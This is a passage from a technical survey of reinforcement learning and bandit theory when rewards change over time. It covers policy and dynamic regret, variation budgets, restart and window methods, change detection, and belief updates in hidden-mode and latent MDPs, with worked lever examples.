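Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, propose a different measure, policy regret, which compares the learner with what a fixed action would have earned if the adversary had reacted to that action instead. If the reward at step t depends on the whole history of actions, policy regret is

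max over a of Σₜ rₜ(a, …, a) − E[Σₜ rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)],

whereas static regret uses rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, a) in the first sum. For an oblivious adversary the two are the same. In the three-state example, the analogous comparison between policies gives a policy regret of zero.

The two measures can also differ in the opposite direction. Suppose pulling the left lever makes both levers give no reward in the next round. A learner that always pulls left has almost no static regret, because after the first round the right lever would have given no reward either. Arora and colleagues describe such a learner as making its competitors look bad.

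They also prove that no learner can keep policy regret low against every adaptive adversary. The learner has no information when it makes its first move, so there is some action y that it chooses first with positive probability p. The adversary can then give a reward of 0 in every later round if the first action was y, and 1 per round otherwise. The learner's expected policy regret is about pT, but its static regret is zero because every action earns the same reward after the first round. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) extends this argument to processes with states.

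Policy regret can grow more slowly than T if the adversary's memory is short, meaning that the reward depends only on the current action and the m before it. The learner can then repeat each action for a batch of b rounds and pass only the average reward to an ordinary bandit algorithm. Only the rewards in the first m rounds of each batch depend on earlier batches. If the original algorithm has regret of order √T, the batched version has policy regret of about √(bT) + mT/b, which is of order T^(2/3) when b is near T^(1/3).

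Retraining a reward model on the policy's outputs makes the adversary adaptive. If we treat each reply as a single action, an experts algorithm can still achieve low static regret over the retraining rounds. But low static regret would only show that the policy scored well against alternatives on reward models trained on the policy's own outputs. If we model a conversation as an MDP, even this guarantee no longer holds.

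A bound on policy regret requires limited memory. A developer who trains each reward model from scratch on the latest comparisons nearly meets this condition. If the developer keeps every comparison, or starts each reward model from the last one, early outputs can affect rewards indefinitely. Even with limited memory, the guarantee can be weak. With ten retraining rounds and a memory of one round, the leading term of Arora and colleagues' bound is about 9, when the largest possible regret is 10, and this leaves out the original algorithm's constants.

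Dinh, Mguni and colleagues (2021), in *Online Markov Decision Processes with Non-oblivious Strategic Adversary*, recover a √T bound on policy regret when the adversary follows a no-regret algorithm. It's unclear whether retraining a reward model meets that condition, because the developer fits the model to human comparisons rather than playing a game against the policy.

### Does a no-regret learner average its rewards?

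The no-regret algorithms above roughly learn the average reward, which is also the basis of the benchmark. Weighted majority and the occupancy-measure method both rank their options by total past reward, and one of Yu and colleagues' algorithms computes the optimal policy for the average reward so far plus some random noise.

In the two-lever task, weighted majority with c = 1.08 earns about 551 on average, 9 less than always pulling left. At round 1,000 it typically favours left by about 10,000 to one. But if regime B continued, it would start to favour the right lever after about round 1,200, as the sample-average learner would.

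The definition of no regret doesn't require any of this, because it limits only how far a learner can fall below the benchmark. Suppose weighted majority instead combines three experts: "always left", "always right", and the learner from the previous section that uses a constant step size of 0.1. Under the guarantee that Even-Dar and colleagues assume for experts algorithms, the combination earns at most √(1000 ln 3), or about 33, less than the best of the three. This holds for any payoffs fixed in advance, so the combination is never more than about 33 behind the best fixed lever. In the two-lever task, the constant-step learner earns about 795, so the combination earns at least about 762, which is more than 200 above the benchmark. By round 1,000 the combination almost always pulls right.

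So two learners with the same kind of guarantee can end training with opposite behavior. The guarantee also does not determine the final policy, since a learner's choice in the last round can change its total reward by at most 1. Predicting what a no-regret learner will do once its weights are frozen requires knowing its update rule and its history.

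## Following a moving reward: dynamic regret and variation budgets

In the two-lever task, weighted majority finishes about 9 rewards behind the best fixed lever, but about 249 behind a policy that changes levers at the swap. The 249 is its dynamic regret, the reward a learner loses relative to the sequence of policies that are each optimal for the reward of their moment. If lever k pays μₜ(k) on average in round t, and the learner pulls lever kₜ, then

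Dynamic regret(T) = Σₜ [maxₖ μₜ(k) − E μₜ(kₜ)].

In the task, the sample-average learner has a dynamic regret of about 240, compared with about 5 for the constant-step learner with α = 0.1. As the coin-flip example showed, no learner can keep up with every possible sequence of rewards. A useful guarantee therefore has to assume a limit on how much the rewards change.

### The variation budget

Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, limit the total change in the average payoffs over the run:

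Σₜ maxₖ |μₜ₊₁(k) − μₜ(k)| ≤ V.

V is the variation budget. The swap in the two-lever task uses 0.6 of it, as would a slow drift between the same rates in 600 steps of 0.001. Random variation in individual payoffs uses none of it, because only changes in the average payoffs count.

With K levers and a budget V, the lowest dynamic regret a learner can guarantee is of order (KV)^(1/3) T^(2/3), up to a factor logarithmic in K. To prove that no learner can do better, Besbes and colleagues divide the run into blocks of n rounds. In each block, one randomly chosen lever has a mean reward of 0.5 + ε and the others have a mean reward of 0.5. The choices are independent, so nothing learned in one block helps in the next.

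A learner needs about 1/ε² pulls to tell a payoff rate of 0.5 + ε from one of 0.5. If ε is about 1/√n, a block of n rounds ends before the learner can reliably find the good lever, so it loses about ε per round, or √n per block. Over T/n blocks, the loss is T/√n. Shorter blocks would increase the loss, but each new block uses up to ε of the variation budget V, so the whole run uses about T/n^(3/2). Setting this equal to V gives n = (T/V)^(2/3), and the loss becomes V^(1/3) T^(2/3).

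For a run of 1,000,000 rounds, ignoring constants and the number of levers, this gives:

| Variation budget | Block length | Regret | Loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10% |
| 100,000 (a tenth of T) | about 5 | about 464,000 | about 46% |

When the budget is fixed, a run must be eight times as long to halve the loss per round. When the budget is proportional to T, the loss per round stays the same however long the run, so there is no guarantee that the learner ever catches up. With unchanging rewards, the loss per round over 1,000,000 rounds is about 0.1 per cent.

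### Why restarting works

A learner with low static regret can reach this rate if it regularly discards what it has learned. Besbes and colleagues do this by restarting Exp3 every n rounds. Exp3 is essentially weighted majority run on estimated payoffs, with some forced exploration.

Within a block, Exp3 loses about √n against the best fixed lever. That lever may fall behind as the rewards drift, but if the payoffs change by a total of v during the block, the lever that was best at the start is never more than 2v below the current best. Adding up the blocks gives a total loss of about T/√n + 2nV. Longer blocks reduce the first term by giving better estimates, but increase the second by including more outdated evidence. The two terms balance when n is about (T/V)^(2/3), the block length from the lower bound.

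Besbes and colleagues simulated two levers whose payoff rates followed opposite sine waves, with a variation budget of 3 and runs of 3,000 to 40,000 rounds. Regret grew as about T^0.70, close to the predicted T^0.67. When the budget was proportional to √T, the fitted exponent was 0.92 rather than the predicted 0.83, so the formula is only a rough guide at these run lengths.

The budget measures how much the rewards change, but one can also count how often they change. If the rewards are constant over each of L stretches, a good learner's regret is of order √(LT). For a single swap of 0.6 in 1,000,000 rounds, L is 2, so √(LT) is about 1,400, while V^(1/3) T^(2/3) is about 8,400. The budget formula is pessimistic here because its worst case spreads the same total change over many steps, each too small to detect in time.

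### Windows, optimism and drifting transitions

Instead of restarting, a learner can average only the last W observations (a sliding window). Under bandit feedback, it also needs a way to recheck levers it has stopped pulling. Upper-confidence-bound (UCB) methods add a margin to each lever's estimate, which shrinks with more observations of that lever, and pull the lever with the highest total. If the learner has not pulled the right lever for a while, its old pulls drop out of the window, its margin grows, and the learner tries it again. The greedy learner whose estimate for the right lever stayed at 0.2 had no margin to make it try that lever again.

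Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, extend this approach to MDPs, with one budget for changes in the rewards and another for changes in the transitions. Their benchmark at each step is the best long-run average reward possible if the current MDP lasted forever. The learner uses data from the last W steps to build a set of plausible MDPs, then follows the optimal policy for the one with the highest achievable reward. It recomputes the policy at least every W steps, and sooner if its recent experience of some action in some state has doubled.

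Estimating the MDP from a window of recent steps can fail badly when the transitions drift. Suppose a robot moves between two rooms, each with two buttons. At any moment, one button in each room opens the door and the other does nothing, and the buttons swap roles every 1,000 steps. If the robot's policy switches buttons at the wrong times, it can press the dead button on almost every step. In a construction by Cheung and colleagues, a window of 4,000 steps then contains only two crossings. In each room, one button seems to open the door once in 1,001 presses and the other never. Crossing therefore takes about 1,001 steps in the estimated MDP, although one step was enough in every MDP the robot faced.

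The usual margins don't fix this. Even in the most favourable MDP within them, the number of steps needed to travel between states still grows roughly as √W, and the regret bound grows with this travel time. Cheung and colleagues therefore widen the margins on the transition probabilities. If the widened set contains the true current transitions, the learner can plan with an MDP in which travel is quick. Otherwise, the transitions must have changed a lot during the window, which can't happen often because it uses up the variation budget. With budgets B_r for rewards and B_p for transitions, the regret is of order (B_r + B_p)^(1/4) T^(3/4), leaving out factors for the size of the MDP and the travel time.

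Drifting rewards alone do not cause this problem. An average of past payoffs always lies between the lowest and highest payoffs, and if the transitions are fixed, old data about them stays valid. If we drop the transition terms from the paper's bound, the best window gives B_r^(1/3) T^(2/3), which has the same dependence on the budget and T as in the bandit case.

A different problem arises when the learner infers the reward from shared features. *Efficient Learning in Non-Stationary Linear Markov Decision Processes* (Touati and Vincent, 2020) studies rewards that are a weighted sum of known features. The learner fits the weights by least squares and gives old data exponentially less influence. Touati and Vincent found an error in four earlier analyses of forgetting in linear bandits, which had in effect assumed that weights fitted to a window of data differ from the current true weights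 by no more than the drift during that window.

A small example shows why this can be wrong. Suppose the true weights are (1, 0), and the learner observes a reward of 2 for an option with features (2, 1). The weights then change to (0, 0), and an option with features (1, 0) earns 0. The only weights that fit both observations are (0, 2). They are 2 away from the current weights, although the true weights moved by only 1. The fit also attributes all the reward to the second feature, whose true weight was 0 throughout. The corrected bounds grow as T^(3/4) instead of T^(2/3).

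### Scheduled restarts in MDPs

*Model-Free Non-Stationary RL* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) applies restarts to Q-learning in episodes of H steps. Its algorithm, RestartQ-UCB, starts every estimate at the highest possible value and lowers it as data comes in, so untried actions look attractive. It resets everything on a fixed schedule.

Between resets, drift can raise an option's true value above its estimate, and the learner might then never try it again. RestartQ-UCB prevents this by adding a bonus based on how much the optimal value could have changed since the last reset. Changes in transition probabilities count H times as much as changes in rewards, because a step to the wrong state can lose all the reward in the rest of the episode. The regret is of order Δ^(1/3) T^(2/3) in the total budget Δ and the number of steps T. The full regret bound matches the paper's lower bound except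 for a factor of H^(1/3).

*Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues, 2025) points out that RestartQ-UCB forgets everything when it restarts, whether or not anything has changed. It proposes three remedies. A partial restart raises each estimate only by the most that the optimal value could have changed. If an option's estimate is 1 and the rewards could have changed by at most 0.5, the estimate rises to 1.5 instead of a theoretical maximum of, say, 20. An adaptive restart happens when the learner expects to earn more over the rest of the run by relearning than by continuing. A selective restart adjusts only the estimates on the path to the change.

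In simulations, the new restarts cut dynamic regret by 74 per cent compared with RestartQ-UCB in a random MDP, and by 91 per cent in a task designed to be hard to explore. However, partial restarts require knowledge of the variation budgets. The adaptive rule compares current reward with the best reward so far, so the learner never restarts if a neglected option becomes much better while the current one stays the same.

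### Detecting change without knowing the budget

The best length for a fixed window or schedule depends on the variation budget, which is usually unknown. Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, remove the need to know it with a method called MASTER. The method starts copies of a base algorithm that works in a stable environment, at randomized times and with different planned durations. At each moment, the learner follows and updates only the active copy with the shortest planned duration.

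Running copies for different lengths of time lets the learner detect changes of different sizes. A copy that runs for n rounds can measure payoffs to within about 1/√n, so 100 rounds are enough to notice a change of 0.1, while a change of 0.01 takes about 10,000. New copies also explore again, so the learner can notice an improvement in an option it had abandoned. The base algorithm must produce an optimistic estimate of the best achievable reward. In a stable environment, this estimate is at least as high as the true value, and the learner's average reward is not far below the estimate. If the rewards contradict either condition, the environment has probably changed, and the learner starts again.

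MASTER's regret is of order √(LT) or Δ^(1/3) T^(2/3) + √T, whichever is smaller. These rates are the best possible even for a learner that knows L and Δ. When there are L stretches of constant rewards, methods with fixed windows, restarts or fading achieve regret of order L^(1/3) T^(2/3) at best, even if L is known. For MDPs that never restart, MASTER still needs to know the longest travel time between states to reach its best rate.

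| Source | How the learner forgets | What it must know | Order of the regret bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Besbes and colleagues (bandits) | Scheduled restarts | Total budget | V^(1/3) T^(2/3) |
| Cheung and colleagues | Sliding window, wider margins | Nothing, if a second algorithm tunes the window | (B_r + B_p)^(1/4) T^(3/4) |
| Mao and colleagues | Scheduled restarts, extra bonus | Total budget | Δ^(1/3) T^(2/3) |
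| Touati and Vincent (linear) | Fading weights | Total budget | Δ^(1/4) T^(3/4) |
| Wei and Luo (episodes) | Restarts after detected changes | Nothing | The smaller of √(LT) and Δ^(1/3) T^(2/3) + √T |

An algorithm with an optimal regret rate can still perform poorly over realistic horizons. In simulations reported in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (2024), MASTER did worse than random restarts and worse than a UCB learner that restarts when a statistical test detects a change.

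These bounds all assume passive drift, in which the reward changes regardless of what the learner does. When developers retrain a reward model on the policy's outputs, the policy's behaviour helps determine how much of the variation budget the run uses, so the guarantees no longer apply directly.

### Regret on every interval

Another approach avoids restarts by requiring low static regret on every interval of the run. A learner that loses only about √n against the best fixed choice on every interval of n rounds cannot keep following an old reward for long. Many researchers expected this property, called optimal interval regret, to imply optimal dynamic regret.

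*On the Relation Between Interval Regret and Dynamic Regret* (Wang, Zhao and Zhou, 2026) proves that optimal interval regret does not in general guarantee optimal dynamic regret. The setting is online convex optimization, where the learner picks a point in a convex set each round and then sees a loss function. Dynamic regret compares the learner with any sequence of points, and the path length P is the total distance that this sequence moves. The best possible dynamic regret over T rounds is about √(TP). The paper constructs linear losses on a ball, with decisions that have optimal interval regret but dynamic regret of at least order P^(2/5) T^(3/5). With P = 1 and T = 1,000,000, that is about 4,000 instead of 1,000, ignoring constants.

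Whether optimal interval regret implies optimal dynamic regret depends on the shape of the decision set. For linear losses on a polytope, they show that it does, with constants that depend on the polytope. If the transitions are known and fixed, learners that choose an occupancy measure in each episode face linear losses on a polytope, so the result appears to apply to them.

Switching regret is the sum of the static regrets over the segments of any division of the run. A guarantee on switching regret can be turned into one on dynamic regret by replacing the moving benchmark with a benchmark that stays still for long periods and then jumps. If the replacement stays within ε of the original, it needs at most P/ε jumps, but the approximation can increase the regret by up to about εT. For losses with strong curvature, this gives a rate of about √(TP), which is worse than the best possible.

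*From Switching to Dynamic Regret* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the original sequence with a random one that equals it on average in every round. Errors in opposite directions then cancel, and the replacement adds only about ε²T to the regret. Balancing this against P/ε gives T^(1/3) P^(2/3), the best possible rate up to logarithms. With P = 1 and T = 1,000,000, the rate falls from about 1,000 to about 100. The random sequence exists only in the proof, so the learner never has to generate it.

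### Changes that leave the best policy alone

Path length counts only movements of the benchmark, while the variation budget counts every change in reward. Suppose the left lever's payoff rate alternates between 0.9 and 0.6 every 100 rounds, and the right lever's alternates between 0.3 and 0 at the same times. Left is always better by 0.6. Over 1,000,000 rounds, the changes add up to a variation budget of about 3,000, and the formula bounds the loss at about 14 per cent per round. The bound based on the number of changes is about 10 per cent. But a learner that finds the left lever and stays with it loses almost nothing. Similarly, a retrained reward model that scores every reply 0.2 higher would add 0.2 to the variation budget without changing which replies are better.

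Counting only the rounds where the best lever changes can also overstate the difficulty. If two levers differ by 0.001 and trade places every 1,000 rounds, the best lever changes 999 times in 1,000,000 rounds. Staying with one lever throughout would lose only 500 rewards, less than the √T (here 1,000) lost to learning anyway.

Suk and Kpotufe (2021), in *Tracking Most Significant Arm Switches in Bandits*, count a change only when it makes every lever a bad choice. A lever incurs significant regret if, over some interval, its total shortfall against the best lever of each round exceeds roughly the square root of the product of the number of levers and the interval's length. A significant shift happens once every lever has incurred significant regret since the previous significant shift. Until then, a learner can safely keep pulling at least one lever.

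Neither of the examples above contains a significant shift, but the two-lever task does. The right lever incurs significant regret early in regime A. After the swap, the left lever falls behind by 0.6 a round, and its regret passes the threshold after about six rounds, so the swap counts as one significant shift. The regret guarantee depends on the number of these shifts, however many other changes there are. *Tracking Most Significant Shifts in Infinite-Armed Bandits* (2025) extends the idea to bandits with infinitely many levers.

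### Reacting and forecasting

Windows, restarts and fading weights react to changes after they happen, so the learner lags behind. If the drift follows a pattern, the learner can instead try to predict the next reward. *Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues, 2020) uses past data to estimate how well a policy would have done in each earlier episode. It then fits a curve to these estimates over time and adjusts the policy to maximize the performance the curve predicts for the next episode.

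This weights the past differently from forgetting. If a straight line is fitted to the results of four past episodes, its prediction for the fifth is a weighted sum of those results, with weights −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 from oldest to newest. If the left lever's rate was 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, while the right lever's was 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the average favours left and the latest rates are equal, but the fitted lines predict 0.4 for left and 0.6 for right. The negative weight means that doing well in the oldest episode counts against a policy. Chandak and colleagues also observe that minimizing performance on some past episodes can help a policy do better in the future.

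In three simulated problems, their method was more robust to drift than two methods that adapt online. *Tempo Adaptation in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2023) forecasts the next MDP itself from recent noisy observations of what drives the change, then optimizes a policy for it.

Forecasts are more sensitive to noise than plain averages. In the four-episode example, the forecast has 1.5 times the variance of a single result, while the plain average has a quarter of that variance. Forecasts also help only when rewards change in a predictable pattern. In the lower-bound construction of Besbes and colleagues, each block's good lever is independent of all earlier ones, so no forecast can help.

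### The cost of recomputing values

Regret bounds measure lost reward, not computing time. In *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning*, Papadimitriou and Peng (2023) study how long it takes to update the optimal value of an already solved MDP when a single state-action pair changes. For an MDP with S states, A actions and H steps, they prove that each update takes time close to S·A·H in the worst case, averaged over a long sequence of changes. This holds even if the algorithm only has to distinguish an optimal value of at least H/4 from one of at most H/100.

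The proof assumes the strong exponential time hypothesis, a widely accepted conjecture that, in the worst case, no algorithm solves a standard logic problem much faster than trying every possible answer. Papadimitriou and Peng encode a search through pairs of sets as an MDP and feed in some of the sets as a series of small changes to it. If the value could be updated much faster, the search would run faster than the conjecture allows.

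They state the result for changes to either a reward or the transition probabilities, but their proof changes only transitions. A single reward matters much less than a single transition for a coarse estimate of the value. An episode collects the reward for a given state, action and step at most once, so if rewards lie between 0 and 1, changing one of them changes the optimal value by at most 1 out of a possible H. Redirecting one transition can change the optimal value from H/2 to 0.

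If the reward for one action in one state changes by x, a fixed policy's value changes by x times how often the policy takes that action in that state, because value is linear in the rewards. Finding the new best policy is harder, because one change can alter the best action in almost every other state.

When the only change is a new action, the time to update an approximate solution depends on the accuracy and the number of steps, not on the number of states. After other changes, Papadimitriou and Peng suggest that restarting may be better than updating. Their argument concerns the worst case, though, and Csáji and Monostori found that updating worked better in their scheduling experiment.

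### Freezing a learner that tracks well

Like static regret, dynamic regret is a total over the whole run, so a bound on it constrains the policy little at any one moment. With a variation budget of 1 over 1,000,000 rounds, a learner could earn nothing in the last 10,000 rounds and still meet a regret bound of order 10,000.

With restarted Exp3, the frozen policy can depend heavily on timing. The algorithm gives all levers equal weight at the start of each block, so freezing it just after a restart produces a policy that chooses at random. Freezing it at the end of a block usually produces one that prefers the lever with the highest payoff in that block. Both policies come from the same run, under the same regret bound. If the payoff rates in the two-lever task swap after the freeze, a policy frozen on the better lever loses 0.6 a round for as long as the new rates last.

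## Optimal behaviour when the current reward function is hidden

Even with frozen weights, a policy that reads its recent rewards can respond when the payoff rates swap. We can determine the best response exactly once we specify which reward functions are possible, how likely each one is, and what evidence the agent receives about them.

### Acting without evidence

If the agent gets no evidence about the current reward function, it can minimise its average loss by following the policy that is optimal for the posterior mean reward, which is the average of the candidate reward functions weighted by their probabilities. The loss is measured against the best policy for the true reward. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) shows this for the problem of inferring an expert's reward function from the expert's behaviour, which usually leaves many candidates.

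The proof uses the linearity of value. If nothing the agent sees depends on the reward function R, a policy has the same occupancy measure η whichever R is true. Its expected value is therefore

E[V(R)] = Σₛ,ₐ η(s, a) E[R(s, a)].

When the current reward function is hidden, the agent can compute a policy's expected value by weighting its value under each possible reward function by that function's probability and summing. The policy that maximises this sum also minimises expected loss relative to the best policy for the true reward, because that best policy's value does not depend on what the agent does. The best fixed policy for a whole run maximises the same sum, with each probability replaced by the share of time that reward function is in force.

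Now take three levers and two equally likely reward functions:

| Lever | Payoff under R₁ | Payoff under R₂ | Mean payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Right | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Safe | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The agent should pull the safe lever, even though it is not the best lever under either reward function. An agent that optimised for the likelier reward function would never pull it. If R₁ had probability 0.55, that agent would pull the left lever and earn 0.55 on average instead of 0.6. The left lever becomes the better choice only when the probability of R₁ exceeds 0.6. Ramachandran and Amir also prefer the mean to the single most probable reward function as an estimate, because the distributions they work with typically have several peaks.

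The result no longer holds once the agent's observations contain evidence about the current reward function. If the function stays the same for ten rounds and the agent sees its payoffs, it can identify the function by pulling the left lever once. It earns 0.5 on average from that pull and 9 from the other nine rounds, for a total of 9.5, compared with 6 from always pulling the safe lever.

### Hidden modes and the belief update

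*An Environment Model for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Yeung and Zhang, 1999) introduced the hidden-mode MDP for environments that return to earlier conditions. One example is a lift controller that faces a morning rush, an evening rush and quieter hours. A learner that tracks only the latest conditions has to relearn each mode whenever that mode returns.

All modes have the same states and actions, and the agent sees the state but not the mode. In mode m, action a leads from state s to state s′ with probability Yₘ(s, a, s′), and the reward r has probability Pₘ(r | s, a). After each step, the mode changes from m to n with probability Xₘₙ, whatever the agent did.

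This is a special case of a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the agent sees only observations that depend on a hidden state. To write it as a POMDP, we treat each mode–state pair (m, s) as a single hidden state and the visible state s as the observation. The probability of moving from (m, s) to (n, s′) is Xₘₙ Yₘ(s, a, s′).

A hidden-mode model, as a special case of a POMDP, is easier to learn and solve than the general form. Choi and colleagues simulate a pair of traffic lights with 8 states, 3 traffic modes and 2 actions. By their formulas, the hidden-mode model has 393 parameters, compared with 1,152 for the equivalent POMDP. Their learning algorithm for hidden modes needed less data and much less time than the general one. A later paper, *Solving Hidden-Mode Markov Decision Problems* (Choi, Zhang and Yeung, 2001), reports cutting the time and memory needed to compute the best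 policy by several orders of magnitude.

The agent's whole history matters only through its belief state, so an optimal policy can choose actions from the current state and the belief alone. Let bₜ(m) be the probability of mode m at step t, given everything the agent saw before that step. The agent takes action a in state s and sees the reward r and the next state s′. Bayes' rule multiplies each mode's probability by the probability of these observations in that mode:

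b′(m) = bₜ(m) Pₘ(r | s, a) Yₘ(s, a, s′) / Z,

where Z is the sum of the numerators over all modes. The agent's choice of action adds no evidence, because it depended only on what the agent already knew. The mode may then change before the next step, so

bₜ₊₁(n) = Σₘ b′(m) Xₘₙ.

The update assumes that the agent cannot influence the mode. If it can, Choi and colleagues suggest letting the probabilities Xₘₙ depend on the action, as in an MDP. An optimal agent would then value an action partly for the reward function it tends to bring about.

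### Three losses in a row

In a hidden-mode version of the two-lever task, the agent knows the payoff rates in both regimes, sees only the payoff of the lever it pulls, and expects the regime to switch with probability 0.01 after every round. Let b be the probability the agent assigns to being in regime B.

Suppose it has been pulling left and winning. A win has probability 0.8 in regime A and 0.2 in regime B, so each win divides the odds of B by 4. But the possible switch moves the belief from b′ to 0.01 + 0.98b′, so it can never reach zero. It settles where the two effects balance:

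b = 0.01 + 0.98 · b/(4 − 3b).

This rearranges to 3b² − 3.05b + 0.04 = 0, whose smaller solution is about 0.0133. A loss has probability 0.2 in A and 0.8 in B, so it multiplies the odds of B by 4. Before the first loss the odds are 0.0133/0.9867, or 0.0135. Afterwards they are 0.0539, which is a probability of 0.051, and the possible switch raises this to 0.060. The next two losses work in the same way:

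| Left lever pays 0 | Belief in B before the pull | After Bayes' rule | After the possible switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| First time | 0.013 | 0.051 | 0.060 |
| Second time | 0.060 | 0.204 | 0.210 |
| Third time | 0.210 | 0.515 | 0.514 |

After three losses, the probability b that the agent is in regime B is slightly above one half. Pulling left gives an average reward of 0.8 − 0.6b and pulling right gives 0.2 + 0.6b, so the agent should switch from left to right as soon as b exceeds one half.

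Starting from an even belief, five wins bring b within 0.001 of its minimum, so a longer winning run makes almost no difference. The sample-average learner needed 600 rounds to overcome its memory of 600 rounds, but this agent's memory is limited by how often it expects the regime to switch.

After a swap, the agent takes about four or five rounds on average to change levers. Once it has settled on the better lever, unlucky results make it choose the wrong one in under 2 per cent of rounds. In the original task, with one swap in 1,000 rounds, it would collect a total reward of a little under 790, compared with 800 for perfect tracking. It reacts to losses slightly too quickly in this task because it expects many more swaps than occur.

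This agent never needs to explore. In each regime, a loss on the left lever is as likely as a win on the right one, so both outcomes change the belief by the same amount. The levers are therefore equally informative, and the agent can pull whichever has the higher expected payoff.

That changes if we add the steady lever, which pays 1 with probability 0.6 in both regimes. An agent that always pulls the lever with the highest expected payoff moves to the steady lever after the third loss, because at b = 0.514 the other two pay about 0.5 on average. The steady lever's payoffs give no information about the regime. As long as the agent pulls it, the belief drifts towards one half, where the steady lever still has the highest expected payoff, so the agent never leaves it. It earns 0.6 a round on average, while an agent that ignored the steady lever would earn about 0.76.

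### Making the unknown reward part of the state

To escape this trap, the agent has to value the information a pull would give. *Optimal learning* (Duff, 2002) studies Bayes-adaptive MDPs, which do this for an agent that does not know the MDP at all, including its payoff rates. The agent starts with a belief, which is a probability distribution over possible MDPs. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Deep, Sparse Sampling* (2019) combines this belief with the ordinary state to form a hyperstate. The hyperstates form a larger MDP whose transitions are known, because Bayes' rule determines how each observation would change the belief. The optimal policy of this larger MDP is the Bayes-optimal policy for the unknown one.

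In a small example, the agent chooses between the steady lever and a new lever whose win probability is fixed but unknown, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The hyperstate is the number of wins and losses on the new lever. After w wins and l losses, the chance that the next pull wins is (w + 1)/(w + l + 2). The first pull has an expected reward of 0.5, which is 0.1 less than the steady lever's. A win raises the estimated chance of winning to 2/3, and a loss lowers it to 1/3.

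With two rounds to play, trying the new lever first earns 0.5 + 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 0.6, or about 1.13, on average, while the steady lever earns 1.2. With three rounds, the totals are about 1.78 and 1.8, and with four they are about 2.43 and 2.4. So the agent should try the new lever if it has at least four rounds left. Trying it lowers the expected reward in the first round by 0.1 however many rounds remain, but with more rounds left, the agent can use what it learns for longer.

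*A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that a Bayes-optimal agent values information only for the future reward it could bring. The agent therefore needs no exploration bonus like those in the UCB methods of the previous section. It still gets less reward than an agent that knows the MDP because, as *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out, it may have to use some actions to learn about the MDP.

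Computing the Bayes-optimal policy is usually infeasible. A small example in the exploration survey has 4ᵏ hyperstates after k steps, which is over a million for k = 10. Duff and Barto (1996), in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, call the general problem intractable, though bandits with unchanging payoff rates are an exception. Each lever in such a bandit has a Gittins index, a number that depends only on that lever's own record, and when rewards are discounted, pulling the lever with the highest index is optimal. This no longer works when a hidden regime changes all the payoff rates together, because each pull is then evidence about every lever.

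*Model-Based Bayesian Exploration* (2013) uses an approximation that takes less computation, a one-step estimate of the value of information. In the four-round example, an agent that assumes it must commit to a lever after one trial expects 0.5 from the trial, then 2.0 over the other three rounds if it wins or 1.8 if it loses. Its expected total is 2.4, the same as for the steady lever. The trial's value is actually 0.03 higher because the agent can give up the lever later, which the one-step estimate leaves out.

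### One mode for a whole episode

In a latent MDP, the hidden mode is one of M MDPs, drawn at random at the start of each episode and fixed until the end. For example, a company might send each conversation to one of several graders without telling the model which. *RL for Latent MDPs* (Kwon, Efroni and colleagues, 2021) gives the belief update, which is the hidden-mode update without the switching step.

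An agent that assumes the regime never switches keeps accumulating evidence. If the two-lever agent starts an episode undecided and wins ten times on the left lever, the odds of regime A are about a million to one, and it would take ten straight losses to bring them back to even. An agent that expects a switch with probability 0.01 starts to favour the other regime after three losses. Certainty is useful if the regime is fixed, but if it changes, the agent that assumed no switching makes the same mistake as the sample-average learner.

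Remembering what happened earlier in the episode can greatly increase an agent's reward. Kwon and colleagues note that the best memoryless policy, which sees only the current state, earns at least 1/M of what the best policy with memory earns, where M is the number of modes. When rewards are non-negative and the modes are equally likely, this holds because a memoryless agent can always follow the best policy for the mode with the highest optimal value. Its rewards in that mode alone contribute at least 1/M of what an agent could earn if it always knew the mode. The bound is nearly tight. With only the 1/0 and 0/1 levers, the best memoryless policy earns half the available reward on average, while a policy with memory loses an average of only half a reward per episode.

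These calculations assume that the agent knows what each mode is like, and learning this can be far harder than identifying the current mode. Kwon and colleagues construct latent MDPs with S states and A actions in which any learner needs at least on the order of

(SA/M)ᴹ / ε²

episodes to find a policy within ε of the best. With 20 states and 4 actions, the factor (SA/M)ᴹ is 1,600 for two modes and about a million for five.

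The construction works like a password. In its simplest version, an episode has M steps and only one sequence of M actions earns a reward, and only in mode 1. In mode 1, any wrong action sends the agent to a dead end. Each of the other modes reverses this at one step, different for each mode, so that the right action leads to the dead end and all the others continue. After that step it behaves like mode 1. As a result, every wrong sequence reaches dead ends equally often at each step, and the learner can't tell when it has four out of five actions right. With 10 actions and 5 modes, the learner has to search 100,000 sequences, and even the right one earns a reward in only a fifth of episodes.

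The task becomes much easier if somebody tells the learner after each episode which mode applied. With these labels, Kwon and colleagues prove a regret bound of order HS√(MAN) for episodes of H steps and N actions in total, with no exponential dependence on the number of modes. In the grader example, the company could provide the labels from its logs. A similar bound holds without labels if every action in every state helps to distinguish the modes, episodes are long enough, and the learner starts with a reasonable estimate of each mode. In simulations with 7 modes, 15 states and 3 actions, the algorithm found the optimal policy when it received the labels, but settled on a worse policy when it had to infer them from a poor starting estimate.

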